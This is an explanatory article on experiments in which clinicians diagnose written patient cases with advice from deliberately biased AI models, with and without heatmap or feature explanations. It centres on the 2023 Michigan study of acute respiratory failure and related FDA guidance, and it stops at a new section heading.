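# Experiments that give clinicians deliberately biased diagnostic models with explanations

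## Why researchers show clinicians a model that is wrong on purpose

A diagnostic AI model takes in information about a patient, such as a chest X-ray or laboratory results, and estimates what is wrong. In most hospitals that estimate goes to a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who then makes the diagnosis. Models make mistakes, and the diagnosis then depends partly on how the clinician responds. To test that response, researchers write up patient cases, attach advice from a model they have deliberately made wrong, and show some participants an explanation of the model's output as well. The best known of these experiments comes from the University of Michigan and appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. The biased model cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations did little to restore it, according to the University of Michigan's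 *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

### The model, its errors and the written case

A diagnostic model usually outputs a number or a short list. In the Michigan study, it was a rating for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, three conditions that can each cause a patient's breathing to fail. In a Japanese trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, it was a list of the ten most likely diagnoses. Developers typically build such a model by feeding it thousands of past cases, each labeled with the diagnosis, and adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. The model can learn to use anything in the data that predicts the label, including signs a doctor would not use.

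Suppose the X-ray machine on a hospital's respiratory ward has a scratched plate that leaves a thin white line at the edge of every film. Most patients on that ward have pneumonia, so a model trained on the hospital's films may rate pneumonia as likely whenever the line appears. The line is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on the diagnosis. Jenna Wiens, a senior author on the Michigan study, gives a more serious example, a dataset in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on it could learn to associate being female with low risk.

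A model that relies on a shortcut is systematically biased, meaning that it is wrong in the same way for a whole group of patients. Two models might each misread 100 films out of 1,000, making both 90% accurate. The first model's errors are scattered among patients with nothing in common. The second has learned the white line, and all 100 of its errors fall on patients from the respiratory ward who do not have pneumonia. It misreads the film of every heart failure patient who is on that ward because no bed was free elsewhere.

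The difference matters for what a human reader can hope to do. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that people can learn to spot systematic errors, whereas random errors have no pattern to spot. If all the errors were random, the best policy would be to follow whichever party is right more often, human or machine, and to do so every time. With systematic errors a person who judges case by case might beat both. (This is a little strong. A radiologist who can plainly see a fracture does not need a pattern to know that the model missed it.)

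These experiments use clinical vignettes, which are written patient cases, sometimes with images and laboratory results, that clinicians diagnose or treat as part of a study. Some researchers invent the patients, while others, including the Michigan group, work from real ones. In an experimental vignette study, researchers change one or more features of the case and hold the rest constant, so that a difference in the clinicians' answers points to a cause (Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt, 2021, *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*). In the experiments covered here, researchers change the AI's advice and the explanation shown with it.

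### Two kinds of explanation and the hope attached to them

For an image, the usual explanation is a heatmap, a colored overlay showing which parts of the picture most affected the model's output. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is a common way to compute one. If the model has rated pneumonia as likely because of a cloudy patch in the left lung, the patch should glow. If it has used the white line, the edge of the film should glow. For data in rows and columns, researchers use a feature explanation, which is a list or chart of the patient data that pushed the output up or down: fever up, normal white cell count down, and so on. (Other styles exist, such as showing similar past cases, but these two dominate the experiments with clinicians.)

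Most explanations of this sort come from a separate calculation made after the model has produced its output. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, point out that such methods only approximate the underlying model, losing information in exchange for being easier to understand.

These experiments test the hope that clinicians who see a model's reasons will notice when the reasons are bad and discard the advice. Several steps have to succeed for this to happen, even in a case that seems as easy as the scratched plate, where any doctor would know that the margin of an X-ray can't show pneumonia. The explanation has to reflect what the model used. The clinician has to look at it, understand what the colors or bars mean, and recognize that the highlighted feature is irrelevant to the disease. Then the clinician has to infer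 that the advice is unreliable for this patient, set it aside, and still reach the right diagnosis unaided. Sarah Jabbour, first author of the Michigan study, placed the difficulty in the middle of this sequence, where clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

There was also a reason to expect the opposite result. Schemmer and colleagues described two possible effects of explanations. An explanation may expose wrong advice by revealing that the advice breaks a basic rule of the task. But people may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and follow the advice more readily, even when it is wrong. This second effect contributes to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. They declined to predict which effect would be stronger.

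### Where regulators adopted the hope

American law contains a version of this idea. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal category of medical devices, and so from device regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Software must meet four criteria to qualify. The fourth is that its makers intend it to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The FDA published its final guidance on these criteria on September 28, 2022, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). The current revision, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), was issued on January 29, 2026, and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding,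 but developers can use it to see how the agency reads the law.

The fourth criterion has the same wording in the 2022 and 2026 guidance, and both times the FDA explains it to mean that clinicians should rely "on their own judgment". Some of the surrounding advice has loosened. In 2022 the agency wanted developers to supply "a summary of the logic or methods relied upon", according to the text reproduced in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*. In 2026 it asks for "a summary of the general approach relied upon", at a level of detail that suits the user. The 2022 guidance also warned that automation bias may be more likely when software offers a single answer instead of a list of options. The 2026 passage on automation bias omits that warning, and the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software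 meets the other criteria.

The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions under both the third and the fourth criterion. The agency has since dropped the exclusion from the third and kept it in the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the overall approach to such software remains the same and that the FDA still has not defined "time critical".

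The FDA guidance and the experiments share the assumption that a clinician with access to the basis for a recommendation can and will check it. But the guidance is not a rule about heatmaps. Under its first criterion, software that analyzes a medical image remains a regulated device however well its output is explained, so a chest X-ray model like Michigan's could not avoid regulation by meeting the fourth. Much of what the FDA recommends under the fourth criterion is documentation of the intended patients, the data behind the algorithm, and the results of validation studies. The closest it comes to a feature explanation is the remark that clinicians benefit from understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient".

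Under the EU's AI Act, users are similarly expected to understand the reliability and risk of bias of a decision-support tool, according to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician who works with AI "the final filter", but adds that human review is not always effective and consistent.

### Why the errors have to be planted

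Researchers would struggle to test the assumption by watching how clinicians respond to a real model's errors, because a decent model makes too few of them. Suppose the model is wrong on one case in twenty and each clinician reads nine vignettes, as participants did in the Michigan study, according to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors. Then 63% of the clinicians would finish without seeing an error. Those who saw one would often have misdiagnosed that patient anyway, and in those cases their answers would not show whether the advice misled them.

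Real errors also cluster. A systematically biased model fails on one kind of patient and performs well on the rest, so a random sample of cases may include few patients from the group it harms. In live care, nobody outside the study knows the right answer yet, and sometimes nobody ever will.

Researchers also cannot make up the shortage by running a faulty model on a ward, because that would mean arranging for real patients to receive wrong diagnoses. Vignettes put no patient at risk, and Sheringham and colleagues found that vignette studies of unequal care contributed most often by testing hypotheses that researchers could not examine directly with real patients. The experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* used an AI, tissue samples and syndromes that were all fictitious, partly for ethical reasons and partly so that nobody's prior knowledge could affect the results. That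 design suits a study of how people absorb bias in general, but it cannot show whether medical training helps a doctor reject a bad reason.

Researchers put wrong AI outputs into the study on purpose so that they know exactly where the errors are. They can also isolate the effect of an explanation by randomly assigning clinicians to see the same patient with either the wrong advice alone or the same wrong advice plus an explanation. Researchers can also plant a fault in the explanation instead of the advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the reasons given for a recommended insulin dose without telling the physicians. It is standard not to tell participants, because those who know that the study is about bad advice will look for it.

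Planting errors in a model makes it harder to judge a study's external validity, which is how far its results hold outside the conditions of the study. This is the standing worry about all of this work. In a study of mammogram reading by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, meant to establish the system's credibility, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. The suggestions came from a simulated AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the study's figures directly to practice. Such experiments could understate or overstate how often clinicians follow wrong advice in practice, and it is hard to guess which. Frequent errors may put readers on their guard, whereas AHRQ warns that clinicians become less vigilant when an AI is rarely wrong. But someone answering a survey about a hypothetical patient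 may take less care than they would with a real one.

### Measuring what the advice did

Most of the experiments report accuracy, the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments. The baseline is clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was about 73% in the Michigan study. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, so a fall of 11.3 points from 73% leaves 61.7%, while a fall of 11.3 percent would leave 64.8%.

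Accuracy combines two kinds of success that doctors prefer to measure separately, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the clinician correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the clinician correctly clears. If 40 of 100 patients have pneumonia and a clinician finds 30 of them, sensitivity is 75%. If the clinician also clears 54 of the other 60, specificity is 90% and accuracy is 84%. A model that rates pneumonia as likely too often will tend to lower specificity and may raise sensitivity.

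None of these figures isolates the effect of the advice on a person's mind. A clinician who gives a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice may have followed it, or may have been wrong already. To tell these apart, Schemmer and colleagues ask for two answers, one before the advice and one after it, and count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree in correctness. That yields two measures:

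- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of right advice that people adopt when their first answer was wrong.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of wrong advice that people resist when their first answer was right.

Both measures run from 0 to 1. A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each by following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which is called appropriate reliance. Following the AI when it is wrong is called overreliance. If explanations help people reject bad advice, as hoped, they should raise the second measure.

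The two can change in opposite directions while accuracy stays the same. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, clinicians are right at first in 70, the AI is right in 80, and no clinician changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Right at the end, no explanation | Right at the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 | 13 |
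| Right | Wrong | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | | **100** | **78** | **78** |

The explanation makes the clinicians easier to persuade, whether the model's advice is good or bad. It raises relative AI reliance from 50% (10 of 20) to 65% (13 of 20) and lowers relative self-reliance from 80% to 50%. Accuracy is 78% either way, so researchers who reported only accuracy would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

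Suppose the same clinicians use a worse model, one that is wrong in 20 of the cases they first got right and right in only 10 of the cases they first got wrong. If they respond to advice at the same rates as before, the explanation leads to 4.5 fewer correct diagnoses in every 100. An explanation that looks harmless with a good model can therefore do harm with a biased one, which is a reason to test it with both.

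Experiments outside medicine give some idea of what to expect. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI's advice. The highlighting helped people accept good advice (relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%) but had no detectable effect on whether they refused bad advice (relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within chance). Casolin and colleagues, with 274 participants, found that neither highlighted features nor examples improved any form of reliance, and that explanations with examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented,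 but people overrode wrong advice about as often with them (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

Hardly any of this work involved people with expertise in the task. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Hospital doctors should be much better at judging an AI's reasons for a diagnosis than lay people are at judging its reasons about hotel reviews, because doctors have years of relevant knowledge. A doctor looking at a chest X-ray, for example, should be more able to see that a highlighted feature has nothing to do with pneumonia.

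## The Michigan experiment with biased models and heatmaps

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in the Michigan team's web survey. All of them cared for patients with acute respiratory failure, and clinicians who saw only outpatients could not join, according to the trial registration reproduced in trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*. Unlike the crowd workers who judged hotel reviews, these clinicians were the likely users of a tool like the one in the study.

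Their median age was 34, and 57.7% were women, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Just under a third had used a clinical decision support tool before. Two-thirds did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, which is the fault that the explanations in this study were supposed to expose. (The same article puts the number of participants at 572. The registration and the university both give 457, which is also the sum of the two randomized groups.)

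### Three diagnoses for every patient

In acute respiratory failure, the lungs suddenly stop supplying the blood with enough oxygen or clearing enough carbon dioxide from it. The study covered three causes, each with its own standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics (drugs that make the body shed fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, so participants assessed each disease separately and then chose treatments.

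This is difficult even with a real patient. In an earlier study from the same group, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) note that X-rays and laboratory tests are often hard to interpret in these patients, who often get the wrong treatment at first.

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group determined the correct diagnoses for a later experiment with the same task. At least four physicians independently read each patient's medical record and rated each disease on a four-point scale, and the average rating settled the diagnosis. Another physician then condensed the history and examination for the survey. The team tried drafts on 15 internists and revised them until the internists consistently agreed that a case held enough information for a diagnosis. Because the panel in such a study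 reads the whole chart and participants read only one page, a participant who disagrees with the panel has not always made a mistake that a colleague would recognize.

### Nine vignettes and six groups

Each clinician worked through nine vignettes. The first two came without AI and set the baseline. The next six came with a model's scores for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, each from 0 to 100. For three of those six patients, the scores came from the standard model, which the team had trained to be reasonably accurate. For the other three, a systematically biased model supplied one of the scores. According to The Hospitalist, the last vignette came with a consultation from a hypothetical colleague, presumably to measure how clinicians respond to human advice. This consultation is not part of the main comparison, which covers the five settings in the registered outcomes (no AI, and each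 kind of model with and without an explanation).

The team randomly assigned each clinician to one of six arms, each with one of three biases and either with or without heatmaps. Each clinician encountered the assigned bias on three patients and saw heatmaps with both kinds of model or with neither. The arms with heatmaps had 226 clinicians in total, and the arms without had 231.

Participants did not know what type of prediction they were looking at, and as far as they could tell, a single tool was scoring all six patients. Three patients are also too few for anyone to learn the pattern of a systematic error, so clinicians would have had to rely mainly on the heatmap to notice the bias.

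The experiment measured the effect of heatmaps more reliably than the harm done by the biased model. The team measured this harm by comparing clinicians' answers with AI to their answers without it. But the vignettes without AI always came first and described different patients, so fatigue, practice or a harder set of cases could account for part of any change. They measured the effect of heatmaps by comparing two randomly assigned groups that went through the same sequence, so those factors largely cancel out.

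Neither comparison can yield the reliance measures that Schemmer and colleagues propose, because participants gave only one set of answers per patient, after seeing the scores.

### Models biased by age, weight and an image filter

The registration on trials.co gives the rule for each biased model:

- **Pneumonia:** always a high score if the patient was 80 or older.
- **Heart failure:** always a high score if the patient's body mass index (BMI) was 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity.
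- **COPD:** always a high score if the team had applied a processing filter to the patient's X-ray.

In every arm, the scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model. A clinician in a pneumonia arm who met an 85-year-old would see an inflated score for pneumonia next to honest scores for heart failure and COPD. (In the registration's wording these models are biased "against" a disease. All three in fact find the disease too often.)

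According to the University of Michigan, the team created the pneumonia bias by training a model to predict age from the X-ray and presenting its output to clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. The group's 2020 study gives a reason to take this kind of bias seriously, because Jabbour and colleagues found that neural networks could predict a patient's age, sex and BMI from a single chest X-ray. They measured the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with the attribute than to a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The networks reached 0.96 for sex and at least 0.90 for age and BMI. Networks could also identify how an image had been processed.

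They then trained networks to diagnose heart failure on data in which one of these attributes was correlated with the disease. In a dataset skewed by age, for example, most patients with heart failure might be over 63 and most patients without it younger. The networks used the attribute and did badly on new patients for whom the correlation did not hold. When the correlation was perfect in the training data, the network often predicted the attribute instead of the disease. A model that diagnoses pneumonia from age alone is therefore roughly what a developer would accidentally get from very badly skewed data. Most real data are less skewed. A model trained on them would probably use a mixture of good and bad features, and its heatmaps would be harder to read than the ones in this experiment.

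Age and weight, unlike a scratch on an X-ray plate, can be medically relevant. Jabbour and colleagues note that older adults are at greater risk of pneumonia in general, and say that a model may be right to learn a link that holds everywhere. The age model is bad because it treats being 80 as sufficient for a diagnosis of pneumonia. A clinician who saw a high pneumonia score for a frail 85-year-old might have found it believable, and even one who worked out that the model was using age might not have thought this absurd. Nothing about a patient's lungs depends on the filter, but the headline results pool the three biases, so they can't show whether clinicians resisted the filter any better than the other two.

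In the arms with explanations, clinicians saw Grad-CAM heatmaps laid over the X-ray. The University of Michigan published two of them. The first is from the standard model, for a patient with pneumonia, and yellow covers the left lung, where a doctor would look. The second is from the age model, for a patient without pneumonia. The lungs are unmarked, and yellow and green cover the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, because bones lose density with age. Some clinicians still diagnosed this patient with pneumonia. Michael Sjoding, one of the study's senior authors, told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the weight-based model's heatmap highlighted body fat.

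Clinicians saw a heatmap only when the model's score was above 50, a natural choice because there is little to highlight when a model finds no disease. The rule suited this experiment because every planted error was a high score. The experiment therefore did not test the bias in Jenna Wiens's example, where a model underestimates women's risk of heart failure. Such a model would give a woman with heart failure a low score, so her doctor would get no heatmap under this rule.

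### One patient as a participant would see her

Jabbour and colleagues' 2025 paper shows a mock patient, to protect the privacy of the real ones, in the format that participants in the later experiment saw. She is 70, smokes heavily, and has a history of COPD. She has also had leukemia that turned into myeloma, another blood cancer. Four days ago a test showed that she was anemic, and today she has come to the emergency department newly short of breath. She takes Spiriva, an inhaled drug for COPD, and Coreg, which doctors prescribe for heart failure and high blood pressure.

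The physical examination appears below the history. She is 170 cm tall and weighs 150 kg, for a BMI of 52. She has no fever, and her blood oxygen is 95% on five liters of oxygen a minute through a nasal tube. Her chest X-ray and a short table of laboratory results come next. Her white cell count is 11.2, a little over the upper limit of 10.0, which might suggest an infection. Her procalcitonin, a substance that tends to rise in bacterial infections, is normal. BNP, a blood marker that rises in heart failure, is listed as "NA".

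This information doesn't settle the diagnosis. COPD is an obvious candidate in a heavy smoker who already has it. Pneumonia is possible given the white cell count, and heart failure is possible given the Coreg, but there is no BNP result to help. The participant rates from 0 to 100 how likely each of the three conditions is to be contributing. In the later experiment, a rating of 50 or more counted as a diagnosis. The participant then selects antibiotics, diuretics, steroids, some combination of these, or nothing.

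Suppose she had been one of the three patients shown with a biased model in the 2023 experiment, and that the right answer was COPD alone. In the heart failure arms, the model would give her a high score for heart failure because of her BMI of 52. In the pneumonia arms, she would be ten years too young to trigger the bias. In the COPD arms, the result would depend on whether the team had filtered her X-ray. If it had, the biased model would give the right answer, but because of the filter.

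Suppose a clinician in the heart failure arm without heatmaps would have put heart failure at 30 on their own. After seeing the model's high score, the clinician remembers the Coreg, reconsiders the missing BNP, and answers 60. The other two answers are unchanged and correct, so the clinician has gone from three correct assessments to two, and may now give diuretics to a woman who does not need them. A clinician in the matching arm with heatmaps would see the same score alongside the patient's X-ray with the body fat highlighted. The researchers hoped this second clinician would see that the model was responding to the patient's size and go back to 30.

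A fixed cut-off makes the measure a little crude. A clinician who moved from 10 to 45 under the model's influence would still count as correct, while one who moved from 48 to 52 would count as misled.

### Accuracy with each model

| Setting | Accuracy | Change from baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
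| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The standard model helped a little, but the biased model did much more harm than the standard model did good. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) draws the same contrast. A hospital that expected the standard model but got the biased one would lose more than the headline figure, because the gap between the two is 14.2 points without heatmaps.

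Jabbour and colleagues report that a person who always gave the more common answer would have been right 68% of the time in the 45 cases of the later experiment. If the 2023 cases had a similar mix, clinicians working alone, at 73%, did only about five points better than that strategy, and clinicians with the biased model did worse than it, with or without heatmaps.

According to The Hospitalist, the loss of accuracy was mainly in specificity, which is to be expected from models that find too much disease. In a made-up example that fits the overall result, 40 of 100 patients aged 80 or over have pneumonia, and the age model gives all 100 a high score. Clinicians on their own find 28 of the 40 cases and correctly rule out pneumonia in 45 of the other 60 patients, for an accuracy of 73%. With the model's scores, they find 30 of the 40 cases, because the advice happens to be right for those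 patients, but rule out pneumonia in only 32 of the other 60. Accuracy drops to 62%, with sensitivity rising from 70% to 75% and specificity falling from 75% to 53%. Heatmaps could have helped by restoring specificity, but in the experiment they did little to improve it.

Only one of the three scores for each patient was biased. How badly the biased model misled people therefore depends on whether its 61.7% figure covers all three diseases or only the one with the biased score. Neither the registration on trials.co nor the university's accounts specify which.

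How much the biased model harmed clinicians' accuracy depends on whether the 61.7% figure covers only the biased diagnosis or all three. If it covers only the biased one, most clinicians still did reasonably well. If it covers all three, the average masks most of the harm. For example, if clinicians did as well on the two unbiased diagnoses as they did with the standard model (75.9%), their accuracy on the biased one must have been about 33%, a fall of 40 points from baseline. The narrower reading seems more likely, because in the later experiment the group counted only the diagnoses for which the model was mostly wrong. There the wrong scores lowered accuracy by 10 points, close to the 11.3 here. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two experiments used different errors.

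### How much the heatmaps could have helped

Clinicians who saw the biased model with heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who saw it without them (the rounded figures in the table give 2.2). That is about a fifth of the 11.3 points lost. The difference was not statistically significant, as Healthcare Dive and others reported, so a gap this size could easily have arisen by chance even if heatmaps did nothing.

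The study can't show that heatmaps do nothing, because its estimate of their effect is too imprecise. If all 457 clinicians finished their three biased vignettes and the accuracy figure counts one diagnosis in each, there were 693 answers without heatmaps and 678 with them. On the further assumption that every answer was independent of the others, a rough calculation puts the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups at about 5 points either way. The true effect of the heatmaps could plausibly lie anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. A 7-point gain would recover over 60% of the accuracy lost to the biased model.

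If the figure counts all three diagnoses, there are three times as many answers and the margin shrinks to about 3 points. That would still include no effect at all, and it would allow a recovery of almost half. (This version is too optimistic, because answers from the same clinician about the same patient tend to be right or wrong together.)

The result does rule out full recovery. If heatmaps had let clinicians disregard the biased scores altogether, the group with heatmaps would have scored about 73%, and it scored 63.9%. The result does not rule out a partial recovery of, say, a third. On the first set of assumptions, the true gain would have to be about 7 points for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of finding it significant. The experiment was therefore likely to detect a heatmap that solved most of the problem, but could easily have missed one that solved only some of it.

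Clinicians who saw heatmaps were more accurate than those who did not, by 1.5 percentage points with the standard model and 2.3 with the biased model. If clinicians had been using heatmaps to detect a faulty model, the benefit should have been much larger with the biased model, but it was only 0.8 points larger. Both estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion, but they look more like a small general benefit, or chance, than like clinicians noticing that a heatmap highlighted the collarbone and disregarding the model's score.

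### What the authors concluded

In their registration on trials.co, the researchers hypothesized that biased models would harm clinicians' accuracy and that image-based explanations would help them partially recover. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the explanations "obvious", with the model focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, and had expected participants to notice. She said this was "surprisingly not the case" and that the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance.

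The team first posted the registration on October 17, 2023, more than eight months after the last clinician had finished the survey, so it can't prove that the researchers chose their outcomes before they saw the data. This concern is fairly mild here, because almost anyone would have chosen overall diagnostic accuracy as the measure, and a team adjusting its story to fit the results would probably not have registered a prediction that the results didn't support.

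Miliard, in *JAMA research*, quotes the paper's statement that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models". This is a little stronger than the results support. The study measured whether diagnoses were correct, and a clinician might recognize that a model is behaving oddly, distrust its score, and still misdiagnose a difficult patient. It would be safer to say that any help the heatmaps gave was too small for the study to detect.

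According to Healthcare Dive, the authors offered several possible reasons for the result. Clinicians may know too little about AI, given that nearly 67% were unaware that models could be systematically biased. They may need more experience and training with explanations. Images may also be a poor way to describe what a model is doing, in which case a description in words might work better. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these reasons. For instance, the 67% figure would support the first only if the clinicians who did know about bias had made better use of the heatmaps. Later sections cover other researchers' work since then on whether the fault lies in the heatmaps or in how clinicians read them.

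The paper also acknowledges that answering a web survey differs from working on a hospital ward, and that the participants were younger than clinicians on average. The participants were also the people who decide on treatment, and other clinicians might understand the explanations better, according to The Hospitalist. Radiologists are presumably the main example, since they spend their working days looking at chest X-rays, whereas a hospital physician often relies on a radiologist's report.

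In an editorial accompanying the paper, Rohan Khera of Yale University and coauthors argued that the usual time pressure on clinicians would probably compound errors from automation bias, AuntMinnieEurope reports. That would make the real harm larger than 11.3 points. But Jabbour and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that clinicians with real patients may feel more pressure to be accurate, which might change how much they rely on AI.

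Khera and coauthors also observed that automation bias may benefit patients where the model performs well. The standard model's small gain in accuracy fits this, since a model can help clinicians only if they rely on it to some degree. But the same reliance does harm when the model is wrong for a particular group, and clinicians in this experiment had no reliable way to tell the two situations apart.

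Sjoding told Axios that helping clinicians understand how a model reaches its decision was "a good aim" but would not necessarily deal with a systemic problem. The week before, federal regulators had announced rules requiring developers to disclose more about how they train clinical decision tools. According to McKnight's Senior Living, Sjoding and his colleagues wrote in the paper that clinicians "may not be able to serve as a backstop against flawed AI", though they could still play an essential role in understanding its limitations. If that is right, someone has to find the bias before clinicians use the model. In the interview with The Hospitalist, Jabbour first asked researchers to validate models carefully and identify biased behavior before anyone deploys them.

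## Other experiments that combined wrong advice with image or feature explanations

Other researchers have given clinicians deliberately wrong advice, both before and after the Michigan team published its results, using different diseases and kinds of explanation. Wrong advice lowered accuracy in the experiments that measured its effect. Explanations seldom made up the loss, although most of the studies were too small to rule out a modest benefit. None of the studies repeated the Michigan design, in which the model was wrong in the same way each time and the heatmap directly showed the source of the error.

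### How much harm wrong advice does on its own

An explanation can only undo the harm that wrong advice causes. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) measured that harm in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* by having every participant judge the same images twice. In Sweden, 181 primary care doctors and 78 medical students looked at 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and decided whether the ear was normal, acutely infected, or had fluid behind the eardrum without an acute infection. They then saw the photographs again in a new order, this time with probability scores from a fictitious AI. The scores favored the wrong diagnosis for three of the 21 photographs.

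Participants' accuracy fell from 41% to 25% on the three images the AI got wrong and rose from 67% to 83% on the other 18. Because the AI was right on most images, overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, so the overall figure alone doesn't show the drop.

The paper's counts of changed answers also give the two reliance measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. Participants who were wrong at first adopted correct advice 51% of the time, and those who were right at first resisted wrong advice 46% of the time. Some of this switching was not due to persuasion, since participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one 9% of the time even when the AI agreed with them. Hedman and colleagues conclude that less experienced doctors were more often misled. This is true on their index of automation bias, but doctors with at least 11 years of experience had the largest drop in percentage points,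 from 56% to 36%.

Wrong advice can mislead specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the simulated AI's suggestions were wrong. That study used no explanations.

One might expect clinicians to become wary once they know that a tool often fails. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases with recommendations that were wrong in 11 of them. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right, and won or lost points accordingly. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations, along with 84% of the right ones. They also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, so some of them were accepting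 advice that they had doubts about. (This was a pilot study with a paid online panel, and nobody independently checked that the participants were clinicians.)

### Antidepressant choices with four kinds of explanation

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested feature explanations with 220 American clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists. The clinicians chose an antidepressant for each of five invented patients. Five experts had scored 24 drugs for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. Accuracy in this study is therefore an average score between 0 and 1 rather than the share of correct answers.

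Each clinician saw five scenarios without AI and 12 with a simulated recommendation, which was wrong in four. In those four, the researchers put one of the experts' lowest-scored drugs at the top of an otherwise reasonable list. For a patient with hypertensive heart disease, for example, the wrong drug was venlafaxine, which guidelines treat as less suitable for such patients.

The recommendations came with one of four things:

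- **No explanation.**
- **A placebo**, a sentence stating that recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes.
- **A feature explanation**, which highlighted four aspects of the medical history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction.
- **Prescribing rules** relevant to the patient, such as favoring sedating drugs for someone with insomnia.

Clinicians scored 0.357 without AI. With wrong recommendations, they scored 0.298 with no explanation, 0.311 with the placebo, 0.262 with the feature explanation and 0.327 with the prescribing rules. With correct recommendations, all four scores were between 0.357 and 0.397, and none differed significantly from the score without AI.

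The paper's section heading for this result, that feature explanations lower accuracy when the recommendation is wrong, is stronger than the data allow. The significant difference is between wrong advice with a feature explanation and no advice, and the wrong advice accounts for much of it. The relevant comparison is with the same wrong advice and no explanation, where the gap is 0.036, about one standard error. The experiment found no sign that feature explanations protected anyone, but it doesn't establish that they lowered accuracy.

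These feature explanations could also hardly have protected anyone. No real model had produced the recommendations, so the highlighted features could not reveal a bad reason as a heatmap over the collarbones could. Clinicians who saw them learned that the tool had used the patient's history, which is reassuring if anything. The prescribing rules gave clinicians something to check the drug against. Scores under wrong advice were highest with these rules, though again the difference could easily be chance.

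The most surprising result is how little the clinicians used the tool. They scored 0.356 both with and without its recommendations, though its top recommendations alone would have scored 0.667. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, against 34% for those with no familiarity. This study is the main exception to the pattern of clinicians following whatever the machine suggests. It is also a weak test of whether explanations prevent overreliance, because there is little overreliance to prevent among people who mostly ignore the advice.

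### Chest X-rays with supporting findings or marks on the image

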